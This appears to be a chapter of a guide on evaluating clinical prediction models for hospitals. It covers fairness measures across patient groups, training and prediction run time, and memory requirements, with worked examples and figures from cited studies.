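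Testing the program's accuracy against cost could not have exposed this bias, because the held-out patients' costs were low for the same reasons as the training patients' costs. Checking each group separately would not have helped, because the program's cost predictions were well calibrated for both. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Even a perfect predictor of cost would have ranked many Black patients below equally ill White patients. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with a measure of need other than cost.

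Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models in the same way on different labels. The table shows two of them, with figures for the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

A comparison scored on cost would rank the first model higher, although it selects about half as many Black patients as the second. Doctors could override the scores but corrected little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores alone and 29.2% if the hospital had enrolled the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

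According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health.

The bias came from the cost label, so leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent it. Including race does not guarantee fairness either. In the transplant study, the only original model whose calibration differed detectably between groups was also the only one that used sex and race as inputs.

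### Measuring the gap between groups

The most common measure of bias is the gap in AUROC between groups, which can be calculated without choosing a threshold. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports these gaps for models that predict death and long stays in intensive care, using 73,181 stays in Boston. The AUROC hardly differed between men and women but fell steadily with age. It was lower for Hispanic patients when predicting death and for Asian patients when predicting a long stay. Adding X-ray reports to the vital signs raised the AUROC for death from 0.878 to 0.894 without widening the gaps.

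A gap in AUROC between groups can appear without bias, because the mix of patients in a group can lower its AUROC, as at the invented specialist hospital without low-risk patients. This may explain part of the decline with age. Serious bias can also leave AUROC unchanged. If a model halved its risk estimates for everyone in group B, the group's AUROC would stay the same, but many of its sick patients would fall below the threshold for treatment.

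Comparing sensitivity, the share of sick patients who score above the threshold, shows whether the model misses more sick patients in one group than in another. Papers often call a model fair under "equal opportunity" if its sensitivity is the same in every group. "Equalised odds" also requires the same rate of false alarms among healthy patients. Both criteria depend on the threshold, so the analyst has to use the one that doctors will use.

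The gaps between patient groups are sometimes small. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports a gradient-boosted model tested on 62,285 cases from MIMIC-IV. The largest gap in AUROC was 0.030, between types of insurance. The share of readmitted patients whom the model missed differed by at most 3.4 percentage points between racial groups. Both gaps were within the limits its developers had set, 0.05 and 10 points, so they did not adjust the model. It still missed nearly 40% of readmissions in every group.

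The gap in calibration compares predicted with observed risks in each group. In their notation, Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, define the error for a group z as

δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z]

Here Y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, and ŝ is the predicted risk. If 12% of a group die and the average predicted risk is 9%, δ is 0.03 and the model understates the group's risk. Low estimates can harm patients directly. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) points out that couples may give up on treatment or lose funding for it if a model understates their chance of a live birth.

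Differences in treatment can distort this measure. If doctors give one group an effective drug more often, fewer of its patients die, and the model will seem to overstate their risk. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate each patient's outcome under the same reference treatment. This works best with data from a randomised trial, where doctors did not decide who got which drug.

Analysts must also choose which groups to compare, and most use sex, age and race. Neher and Wolfson built a program that searches for badly calibrated groups instead. They applied it to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 trial patients. The models had AUROCs between about 0.78 and 0.82 and were well calibrated overall, but each was badly calibrated for some groups. Most of these groups combined three or more characteristics. One model underestimated the risk for 5,013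 patients outside the United States who were slow to get relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, a group that checks by sex or race would not have found. The researchers add that whether a performance gap is unfair also depends on what the model is for and whom its errors hurt.

### Why "fair" has to be specified

When disease rates differ between two groups, a model with imperfect predictions cannot be equally well calibrated for both and also have the same error rates in both. For example, suppose a model gives each patient a risk of either 60% or 10%. In both groups, exactly 60% of the patients given the higher risk are ill, as are exactly 10% of those given the lower risk. The doctor treats everyone with a risk of 60%.

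| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 300 | 150 |
| Risk of 60% | 400 patients, 240 ill | 100 patients, 60 ill |
| Risk of 10% | 600 patients, 60 ill | 900 patients, 90 ill |
| Sensitivity | 240/300 = 80% | 60/150 = 40% |
| False alarms among the healthy | 160/700 = 23% | 40/850 = 5% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but it finds 80% of the sick patients in group A and 40% of those in group B. To reach 80% in group B, the doctor would have to treat 600 more of its patients who have a 10% risk. She would treat 60 more sick people and 540 healthy ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate in group B to 68%. She would also treat people in group B while turning away people in group A with the same risk.

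A formula that follows from the definitions shows that better thresholds can't remove the conflict. Let p be the disease rate in a group and V the share of treated patients who are ill. Then

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V

If the positive predictive value V is 60% and sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the false-alarm rate must be 23% in group A, where the prevalence p is 30%, and 9% in group B, where p is 15%. Neher and Wolfson cite a general proof from 2016 by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

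*The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* evaluates a model that predicts which hospital patients will fall. At the university hospital in the study, the model met the researchers' limits for men and women on both of their fairness measures, but whether it was fair by age depended on the measure used. It met the limit for equal opportunity across age groups but not the limit for the share of flagged patients who did not fall. That share was higher among patients over 40 than among those aged 30 to 40.

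A hospital therefore has to define fairness before it compares models, and it should base that definition on the model's purpose. If a score is used to allocate a limited service, as in the Obermeyer case, it should be calibrated across groups, so that patients with the same score have the same need. For a screening test where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the gap in sensitivity between groups seems more important.

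### Fairness in the FoMoH benchmark

Jeanselme and colleagues compared their six foundation models and the best conventional model on fairness as well as discrimination and calibration. They grouped patients by sex, by race and by how often they used health care. For health-care use, they split patients into three equal-sized bands by the number of days per year with a recorded encounter. Within each grouping, they measured the difference in performance between each group and everyone else, and took the largest difference. The table shows the average AUROC and average gap at Columbia, and the average fairness rank among the seven entries at both sites, where 1 is best.

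| Model | AUROC, Columbia | Gap in AUROC, Columbia | Fairness rank, Columbia | Fairness rank, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTOR | 0.79 | 0.06 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| Mamba | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.32 | 3.75 |
| CEHR-GPT | 0.76 | 0.07 | 3.71 | 3.58 |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.07 | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| CEHR-BERT | 0.73 | 0.09 | 3.90 | 3.67 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 0.68 | 0.08 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Best baseline | 0.76 | 0.14 | 6.12 | 6.33 |

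The six foundation models have similar fairness scores, and the baseline does much worse at both sites. The researchers suggest that pretraining on a large and varied population helps a model work for more kinds of patient. In this benchmark, MOTOR ranks first on both average AUROC and fairness, so a hospital that chose a model by average AUROC would also have got the fairest one.

For individual tasks, checking fairness could change which model a hospital chooses. In predicting stroke at Columbia, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.882 and MOTOR 0.876, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the baseline's AUROC differed by 0.110 between men and women, and MOTOR's by only 0.010. The gaps by race were 0.097 for the baseline and 0.053 for MOTOR, and the gaps by use of health care were 0.130 and 0.053. The baseline's slightly higher AUROC therefore seems a poor reason to choose it.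 The choice is harder for schizophrenia, where the baseline had a clearly higher AUROC (0.807 against 0.759) but a gap of 0.226 by use of health care, against 0.054 for MOTOR.

The baseline's largest gaps in AUROC were between patients who used health care often and those who did not. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the difference was 0.18, compared with 0.08 for MOTOR. This is consistent with sparse records making outcomes harder to predict, although people who rarely see a doctor also differ in other ways.

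Jeanselme and colleagues advise caution about the fairness results because race was missing for 61.7% of patients at Columbia and 44.5% in MIMIC-IV. The racial comparison covers only Black and White patients, who together make up 23% of the people in the Columbia database. Patients with a recorded race may also have fuller records in other respects. The results by sex and by use of health care do not have this missing-data problem, so they are better evidence for the foundation models' advantage.

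### Equality by making predictions worse

A bad model can score well on a fairness measure based only on performance gaps between groups. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* gives an extreme example, a model meant to identify young athletes at high risk of injury. The model found none of the high-risk athletes in any group, so its sensitivity was zero for every group and there was no gap between them. The researchers point out that this does not demonstrate fairness.

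The same thing can happen less visibly when a study gives parity a score of its own. *A Responsible Framework for Assessing, Selecting, and Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares seven kinds of model that predict heart attack and stroke in 9,635 people with type 2 diabetes. Its parity score takes the group whose AUC (another name for AUROC) is furthest from the overall figure:

parity = 1 − max |AUC of group − overall AUC| / overall AUC

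A model that works equally well for every group has a parity score of 1. The researchers added accuracy and parity, using weights that a user can vary, and looked for the highest total. For heart attack they chose GLMnet, a form of logistic regression, which had the highest total at most weights. For stroke the choice depended on the weights, and a random forest scored highest when accuracy had the most weight.

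The table compares GLMnet with the model that had the highest overall AUC for heart attack.

| AUC for heart attack | Random forest | GLMnet |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| Men | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Women | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Black patients | 0.770 | 0.681 |
| White patients | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| Parity by sex | 0.939 | 0.979 |
| Parity by race | 0.925 | 0.967 |

GLMnet performs more evenly across groups than the random forest, mainly because it predicts worse for women and Black patients. Compared with the random forest, its performance is 0.016 higher for men and 0.002 higher for White patients, but 0.058 lower for women and 0.089 lower for Black patients. The random forest's gaps favoured the groups that fairness checks usually aim to protect, but the parity score penalised them as heavily as gaps in the other direction.

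Choosing the model with the higher AUC in its worst-served group would also lead to GLMnet, whose lowest AUC among the four groups is 0.681, compared with 0.673 for the random forest. It seems better to compare the two models for each group, as in the table, and see which groups each model serves better. On these figures, I expect most hospitals would prefer the random forest.

FoMoH's ranks have the same weakness. CORE-BEHRT ranks well above the baseline on fairness, but its average AUROC is 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the baseline. If there were two groups of equal size, the worse-served group would have an AUROC of roughly 0.64 under CORE-BEHRT and 0.69 under the baseline, so even the group that the baseline serves worse would probably be better off with the baseline.

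Gaps between groups are still worth measuring. In the example of 1,000 sick patients, model 2 achieves equality mostly by finding twice as many people in group B. Perfect equality may not be achievable, but *One Size Fits None* (2025), which tested models on several kinds of medical data, argues that a model with known weaknesses can still be useful if staff are clearly warned about them, especially where they have no other decision support.

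### Small groups and noisy gaps

Fairness checks divide the test patients into smaller groups, so each group's score is less certain. In the diabetes study, only 197 people had a stroke, so the test set has about 59 of them, perhaps 22 of whom are women. XGBoost's AUC for stroke was 0.773 in men and 0.645 in women, an apparently large gap of 0.128. By Pollet and McDermott's rule of thumb, the standard error could be up to 0.08 for the men and 0.11 for the women. Because the two groups share no patients, the standard error of the gap is up to 0.13, about as large as the gap.

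Chance has a greater effect when a bias measure takes the largest of several gaps, because the more groups an analyst compares, the larger the biggest chance difference will be. Some of the gaps FoMoH reports for rare diseases are probably due in large part to chance. For lupus, the standard deviation of the gap between the sexes reached 0.143 for one model, so a ranking of models by such gaps partly reflects chance.

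Small performance gaps can reasonably be ignored when a group is small, because they may be noise, but large gaps are still detectable. In the example of 1,000 sick patients, model 1 detects 40% of the 100 in group B, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Its sensitivity in group A is 50 points higher, a gap about ten times that error.

A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one does better for Black patients, rather than exactly how much worse each one does for Black patients than for White patients. This is easier to estimate from the data because both models can be scored on the same people. The transplant study made this kind of paired comparison within each group, but drew no conclusions about a mixed group with only 54 deaths. Neher and Wolfson found that the badly calibrated groups they identified replicated better in new data when they excluded groups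 of fewer than 50 patients.

### Whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere

There is little direct evidence on whether a model that is fair at one hospital will be fair at another. There is good reason to expect that it often won't be, because the gaps between patient groups depend on how each hospital tests, records and treats its patients. For example, a model may work equally well across income groups at a hospital where everyone gets the same blood tests on admission, but not at one where poorer patients get fewer tests.

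*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examines how a model of prolonged opioid use performed in another health system, the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining the model there raised its AUROC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, patients who had taken opioids before and those with several serious illnesses. The model had a positive net benefit overall, but the benefit varied between groups. Retraining a model locally may therefore raise its AUROC without removing bias.

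The FoMoH results are more encouraging, at least for methods. MOTOR had the best fairness rank at both Columbia and MIMIC-IV, and the baseline had the worst, though the order in between changed. Like the AUROC rankings, these results don't show whether a trained model stays fair when it is moved to another site.

The most direct way to find out whether a model works equally well for different groups at a new hospital is to repeat the group comparison there. *Predicting Agitation Events in the Emergency Department Through Artificial Intelligence* did this at an urban hospital that had a different mix of patients and had supplied no training data. It measured discrimination and calibration by age, sex and ethnic group, with confidence intervals for the calibration results.

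### How often studies report fairness

Few developers publish results on whether their models work equally well for different groups of patients. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness measure. About a quarter of the cardiovascular articles used separate models for men and women, and no article in either field used separate models by race. The search dates from November 2023, so newer articles may do better, but *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, a 2026 review of models for kidney injury in cancer patients, still describes fairness evaluation as uncommon.

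Reporting may improve, because TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for articles on prediction models, now includes performance in key subgroups and a discussion of fairness among the items to report. But published results cover only the developers' patients and the groups they chose. To check a model on its own patients, a hospital needs to have recorded which group each one belongs to, and at Columbia, race could not be determined from the records in most cases.

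## Run time: how long training and prediction take

After a hospital has found models it can run and checked how well they predict for its patients, it still needs to know whether they produce predictions quickly enough. Run time is the elapsed time a program takes to complete a task. A run-time figure means little unless the report says whether it covers training or prediction, because a network that takes three days to train may score a patient in a few hundredths of a second.

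### Four stages

| Stage | What the computer does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Turns raw records into the model's input | Before training, and again for each new patient |
| Pretraining | Trains a network on unlabelled records | Once for many tasks |
| Task training | Fits a model to one outcome, including the search for good settings | Once per task, and at every retraining |
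| Prediction | Produces a risk for a patient | Up to thousands of times a day |

A researcher comparing methods repeats the first three stages for every method and task, and hardly cares about the fourth. A hospital that retrains its model once a year also has to prepare data and run the training, but a run that takes a whole weekend is little trouble. A bedside alarm depends on how quickly the program can prepare the patient's latest data and produce a prediction, not on how long training took.

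Prediction speed can be measured as latency, the time it takes to produce one patient's result, or as throughput, the number of patients a machine can score in an hour. Neither can be calculated from the other, because computers often process patients in batches, especially on graphics cards (GPUs).

Suppose a GPU can score one patient in 0.1 seconds or a batch of 64 in 2 seconds. It can then score 36,000 patients an hour one at a time or 115,200 in batches. But each patient in a batch waits 2 seconds for a score, and if new patient data arrive once a minute, the first patient also waits about an hour for the batch to fill. Large batches therefore suit a program that scores every inpatient overnight, but they are too slow for an alarm.

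Some alarms need both a short delay and a high throughput. The Epic Sepsis Model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so in a hospital with 600 inpatients it would have to produce 2,400 scores an hour, or one every 1.5 seconds. A logistic regression can do this easily, but a model that needed a minute per patient would score only 15 of the 600 patients every 15 minutes on one machine.

### Arithmetic and elapsed time

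Some researchers report the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model needs, instead of the time. The count doesn't depend on the machine, so groups with different computers can compare their figures. A hospital needs the elapsed time, which depends on the machine as well:

time = operations / (machine's top speed × share of that speed in use)

It is hard to predict how much of a machine's full speed a job will use, because processors often sit idle while they wait for data from memory or disk, and some calculations have to happen one after another. A job of 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on a machine that can do 10¹⁵ a second takes 10 minutes at full speed, but 50 minutes at a fifth of that speed.

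Operation counts work best for comparing versions of the same network. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, did this with records from SickKids, the Toronto hospital behind PORTER. They estimated the cost of pretraining with a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the total number of tokens, the units it reads, during training. Compared with using separate tokens for a laboratory test and its value, using a single token for both made records shorter, cut the operations by 39.5% and raised the average AUROC by 0.008.

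The formula does not account for which of two kinds of GPU each model was trained on, although the times would differ. It also leaves out the weights that depend on vocabulary size. The single-token version had a vocabulary two to three times larger, so its real saving is probably somewhat less than 39.5%.

Operation counts and run times can also rank models differently. Jeanselme and colleagues report both for the six foundation models in FoMoH. CORE-BEHRT needed the fewest operations for prediction, about a fifth as many as Llama, yet linear probing at Columbia took 0.3 days for both models. That time includes fitting the classifiers as well as running the network, which may hide part of the difference. CORE-BEHRT was the slowest of the six to pretrain, taking 3 days compared with 0.7 for CEHR-GPT. The researchers trained each network until it had almost stopped improving, so pretraining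 time depended on how many passes through the data the network needed as well as how long each pass took.

Any published time should come with the hardware, the batch size and the number of runs. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) gives most of these details for programs that check messages to and from a clinical assistant for problems such as private patient details. On a laptop, handling one message at a time, a small local model took 39 milliseconds. A language model in the cloud took 569 milliseconds on the same messages, with about the same accuracy (99.2% against 98.9%). On another set of messages, the same cloud model took 1,612 milliseconds on average, so an estimate based on only one of the cloud figures could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

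Training time depends mostly on the number of runs. The final pretraining runs in FoMoH total about 270 hours across both datasets, but Jeanselme and colleagues estimate about 1,400 hours when earlier versions of the models are included. Fine-tuning also took many runs, because they tried 15 combinations of settings for each model, with up to ten passes through the training data for each combination. A hospital can skip most of this work if it copies the final settings instead of searching for its own.

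### Twelve models timed on the same records

Times from separate papers are hard to compare because the machines, data and tasks differ. Pollet and McDermott removed most of these differences. They listed 49 models for health records from the literature, chose five families arbitrarily, and added recent networks and conventional baselines to reach twelve entries. AI coding agents rebuilt the models using the same template and tests, so no model received much more care than the others.

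All twelve read MEDS records through one interface and ran on the same task files. The Boston dataset, MIMIC-IV, has 364,627 patients and 881 million events, and the Northwestern dataset, NWICU, has 25,923 patients and 51 million. The researchers could verify the timings for eight of the ten random tasks in Boston and seven of the ten at Northwestern, and they report resource use only for those tasks.

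The table shows six of the twelve entries on the eight Boston tasks. MEDS-Tab-large is the tree model that uses a wide table, and ICU-XGBoost is the tree model that uses inputs chosen by clinicians. MEDS-EIC-AR is a network pretrained to predict the next event in a record and then fine-tuned. RETAIN is a neural network from 2016 without pretraining. Times are averages per task.

| Model | Average AUROC | Data preparation | Pretraining (share) | Task training | Total |
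|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large | 0.9535 | 10.8 h | none | 17.3 h | 28.1 h |
| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 0.9529 | 0.2 h | 1.7 h | 64.0 h | 66.0 h |
| MEDS-EIC-AR | 0.9449 | 0.8 h | 0.3 h | 1.0 h | 2.0 h |
| MOTOR, linear probing | 0.9436 | 0.2 h | 1.7 h | 0.7 h | 2.6 h |
| RETAIN | 0.9267 | 2.5 min | none | 2.6 min | 5.1 min |
| ICU-XGBoost | 0.9111 | 6 s | none | 5 s | 11 s |

The two highest-scoring models, MEDS-Tab-large and fine-tuned MOTOR, tie at 0.9514 across all ten Boston tasks. The small lead in the table comes from leaving out two tasks. Fine-tuned MOTOR takes more than twice as long, so there is little reason to choose it for tasks like these.

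MEDS-EIC-AR scores 0.009 lower than MEDS-Tab-large in about a fourteenth of the time. Whether the time saved is worth the lower score depends on how often the model has to be trained. MEDS-Tab-large takes so long mostly because its table has so many columns. ICU-XGBoost uses the same learning algorithm on far fewer columns and finishes about 9,000 times faster, though its AUROC is 0.04 lower.

FoMoH's conventional models were slow for the same reason. In Boston, they took 6 days for six tasks, close to MEDS-Tab-large's rate of about a day per task. MOTOR took 0.4 days for pretraining and linear probing together. The comparison favours MOTOR a little, because researchers built and tuned several conventional models for each task. Still, a hospital can't assume that tree-based models are faster than neural networks.

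Every model was faster at Northwestern, which had about a seventeenth as many events. MEDS-Tab-large still had the highest average AUROC, 0.856, and took 2.8 hours per task. Fine-tuned MOTOR scored 0.814 in 6.8 hours, while RETAIN scored 0.815 in 11 seconds. A smaller hospital could therefore have matched fine-tuned MOTOR with RETAIN, a ten-year-old design, in about a two-thousandth of the time.

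These figures exclude prediction time, so they can guide researchers and hospitals that retrain models, but they don't show which model suits an alarm. They are also not adjusted for hardware. They come from a cluster with NVIDIA L40S cards, and a different machine might speed up the neural networks more than the tree models, or the reverse. Finally, the times are for the rebuilt programs, and the original developers' code may run faster.

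### Spreading the cost of pretraining

Because one pretrained network serves many tasks, Pollet and McDermott divided the shared costs by the number of tasks. In general, if S is the shared cost, T is the cost of each further task, and K is the number of tasks, then

cost per task = S/K + T

Each per-task pretraining time is the total divided by the eight tasks with verified timings, not by all ten Boston tasks or the 40 in the whole study. Pretraining therefore took 8 × 1.73 = 13.8 hours for MOTOR and 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 hours for MEDS-EIC-AR. FoMoH reports 0.2 days, or about 5 hours, for pretraining MOTOR on the same Boston records. The two teams used different GPUs and may have stopped training at different points, so times for the same design on the same data can differ by a factor of nearly three.

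The choice of K can change which model takes the fewest hours per task. The table shows these hours recalculated for other values of K, with only the pretraining time spread across tasks and data preparation kept at the published figure per task.

| Model | K = 1 | K = 8 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-EIC-AR | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| MOTOR, linear probing | 14.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
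| MOTOR, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

For a single task, MEDS-EIC-AR is more than three times as fast as MOTOR with linear probing. MOTOR becomes faster from 15 tasks on, because it needs less time for each additional task. Some of the data preparation is shared, but the published figures don't separate that part. If all of it were shared, MOTOR would become faster only from 30 tasks on. For fine-tuned MOTOR, K hardly matters, because fine-tuning takes 64 hours per task.

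A hospital should therefore divide the pretraining time by its own number of tasks. If it wants only a sepsis model, it should count all of the pretraining time towards that model. If it downloads a pretrained network, it spends no time on pretraining, but the network may predict less well than one trained locally.

### Language models and small encoders

Language models that extract facts from clinical notes are the slowest at prediction. A small encoder, such as BERT or one of its clinical versions, processes a passage once and labels each word, for example as a drug or a symptom. A generative model such as Llama produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another run through the network, so the model takes longer when a note contains more facts.

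Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, timed both kinds of model on 20 Portuguese hospital notes, using a laptop without a separate GPU. Their encoder, MediAlbertina, had already been fine-tuned to extract clinical facts, while the four Llama models received only instructions and two examples. The F1 score here is based on extracted facts rather than flagged patients.

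| Model | F1 | Time for 20 notes | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina (encoder) | 0.430 | 79 s | 0.7 Wh |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.096 | 30 min | 15 Wh |
| Llama 3.2, 3B Instruct | 0.123 | 82 min | 41 Wh |
| Llama 3.1, 8B Instruct | 0.097 | 103 min | 51 Wh |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.097 | 125 min | 62 Wh |

The encoder was 23 to 95 times faster and much more accurate. Elvas and Carvalho calculated energy use by multiplying each run time by an assumed constant 30 watts for the laptop's processor, so the energy column adds no information beyond the times. The F1 scores are uncertain because they come from only 20 notes, but the encoder's confidence interval (0.34 to 0.54) lies well above those of the Llama models.

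Testing language models with instructions alone is a poor guide to how accurate they can be after fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) compared nine generative models with two BERT models on Japanese case reports. With instructions alone, the best generative model had an F1 of 0.34, against 0.84 for BERT. After fine-tuning, all eight generative models with at least 13 billion weights beat BERT, with F1 scores from 0.88 to 0.91.

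The models had that lead only when they could write long answers. When Han and colleagues limited each answer to 900 tokens, the same eight models scored 0.82 to 0.83, slightly below BERT. Answers for about a fifth of the sentences hit the limit, and those sentences contained about half of all the facts. Raising the limit to 2,600 or 4,096 tokens restored the lead. A hospital that shortens answers to save time can therefore lose the accuracy it chose the larger model for.

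To weigh accuracy against run time, a hospital needs both measured on the same machine. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports both, but for ordinary English and Romanian text rather than clinical notes. The task was to identify how two things named in a sentence are related. On one GPU, small encoders processed 5,381 examples in one or two seconds, while a fine-tuned model with 31 billion weights took about three and a half hours. The large model's accuracy was higher than the best encoder's by 0.5 percentage points in English and 0.8 in Romanian. Few hospitals would wait hours for such a gain when an encoder could finish in seconds, but the gains in Han and colleagues' clinical task were several times larger.

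A compromise is to let the encoder handle most notes and send only the difficult ones to the language model. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a small program that learns which ones to send. It sent 7% of the texts to the language model on one task and 16.8% on another. The researchers calculated, rather than measured, average delays of 71 and 153 milliseconds, assuming 12 milliseconds for the encoder and 850 for the language model. The texts sent to the language model would still take more than 850 milliseconds each.

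Model size alone does not reliably predict how long a model takes to answer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), models took from under a second to more than 150 seconds to answer questions about patients' records. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, took up to 91 and 153 seconds, while non-reasoning models of similar size usually took less than 20. Clinicians interviewed about risk calculators expected an answer in under a minute. By that standard, both reasoning models are sometimes too slow.

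### Whether hours matter beside a life

Many clinicians would consider most of this irrelevant, because computing keeps getting cheaper and a few hours of computing are trivial if a better model saves even one patient.

Long training times matter little when training happens rarely. On the clinical tasks in Boston, the wide-table trees had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.83 for MEDS-EIC-AR. If training takes about as long for these tasks as for the random ones, a hospital that retrains once a year would need one extra day of computing to get the better score. That is worthwhile, and a faster computer would shorten the extra time. Even MOTOR's 66 hours would be acceptable if it predicted better than the trees, but on these tasks it doesn't.

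Run time matters more to researchers, because they train models repeatedly. Fine-tuning MOTOR on the eight Boston tasks took about 512 hours, or three weeks on one machine. Repeating this five times to see how much the scores vary between training runs would take more than three months. Pollet and McDermott left out such repeats because of the computing they required, so part of the uncertainty in their ranking is unknown. Repeats also take computing time from other experiments, which may help patients too.

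The objection is weakest for predictions with a deadline, because a warning that arrives too late to act on can't help the patient. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the original model gave 80 true warnings and had a net benefit of 0.060 at a threshold of 10%. Suppose a slower model gives 88 true warnings with the same number of false alarms, which raises the net benefit to 0.068. The slower model is better if all its warnings arrive in time. If eight of the 88 arrive too late, the two models are equal, and if more do, the faster model is better.

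Faster processors would shorten such delays if hospitals kept using the same models. Better software can also shorten them. *From Token to Token Pair* (2026) describes a way of compressing the input to language models that predict clinical outcomes. It cut their delay by 31% to 63% and left their scores nearly unchanged. But even a 63% cut makes a model less than three times as fast, while the encoder on the Portuguese notes was at least 23 times as fast as the Llama models. Developers can use the time saved to run models that do more computation per answer, as the reasoning models in the Finnish study did. Faster processors don't shorten the hour a blood sample takes to reach the laboratory.

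Without a deadline, a slow model may be adequate. *L2D-Clinical* gives the example of a hospital with 10,000 notes a day. A language model would process them in 2.4 hours, at 850 milliseconds each, and the encoder would take two minutes. Both would finish overnight, so the hospital can choose on accuracy and price. On the Portuguese laptop, the same 10,000 notes would take the encoder 11 hours and the slowest Llama model 43 days.

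The same model can be fast enough for one hospital and too slow for another, so each hospital has to time it on its own machines. If the model triggers an alarm, the hospital should test it at the busiest hour of the day and record the slowest predictions as well as the average, because a fast average doesn't help a patient whose warning comes too late.

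## Memory use: what hardware a model needs

A model that needs more memory than the machine has usually crashes without producing an answer, whereas a slow model eventually produces one. A performance score calculated on a research cluster, where memory is plentiful, doesn't show whether the model will run on a machine with less.

### Peak memory

Programs keep the data they are working on in main memory (RAM) or, if they use a graphics card, in the card's own memory (VRAM). Language models and neural networks that outline organs on scans normally run on a graphics card, so VRAM is often their limit. Gradient-boosted trees usually run on the main processor, where the limit is RAM.

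A program can run only if the machine has enough memory for its peak use, the most it uses at any moment. A program that uses 6 GB for an hour and 20 GB for two seconds will fail on a machine with 16 GB, although its average use is close to 6 GB.

Short peaks in memory use are easy to miss. *Segment Everything, Materialize Nothing* (Isensee, Wasserthal and colleagues, 2026) measured the VRAM of organ-outlining programs with a standard monitor that takes four readings a second. In one run the highest reading was 10.4 GB, while the software's own count for the same program and scan was 20.7 GB. A hospital that bought a 12 GB card based on the first figure would have wasted its money. The researchers therefore ran each program three times and kept the highest reading.

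### From a model's size to its memory

The memory for a model's weights is easy to calculate:

memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights needs 14 GB of memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs 3.5 GB. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits, which is more than the 80 GB cards common in research clusters can each hold.

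A model needs memory for prediction as well as for its weights. A language model stores numbers for every token it has read, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word of its answer. The cache grows with the length of the patient's record. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Llama-3.1-8B used between 15.5 GB and 22.7 GB at 16 bits, depending on the question and the record. Storing the weights at 4 bits lowered this range to between 6.0 GB and 13.0 GB. The gap between lowest and highest stayed at about 7 GB because only the weights had shrunk. The saving in the worst case was therefore 43%, less than the 75% that the formula suggests.

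Training needs far more memory. Adam, a widely used training method, stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the direction in which to change it, and two running averages of past changes. At four bytes each, these take 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for 7 billion weights, not counting the training examples. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models for emergency triage, puts full fine-tuning at 120 GB of VRAM or more.

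LoRA avoids most of this memory use by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of extra ones. In the triage study, it used about a tenth of the memory and reached 50.0% accuracy, against 52.7% for full fine-tuning. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 74 cases, in which the gap would be two cases. Training memory matters to a hospital if it wants to adapt a model to its own patients rather than only run a finished one.

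### Records that cannot leave the hospital

A hospital that sends its records to a cloud service doesn't have to think about memory, because the provider supplies the machines. But Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* that confidentiality often limits cloud use. If the data have to stay in the building, the hospital can use only the models that its own machines can run.

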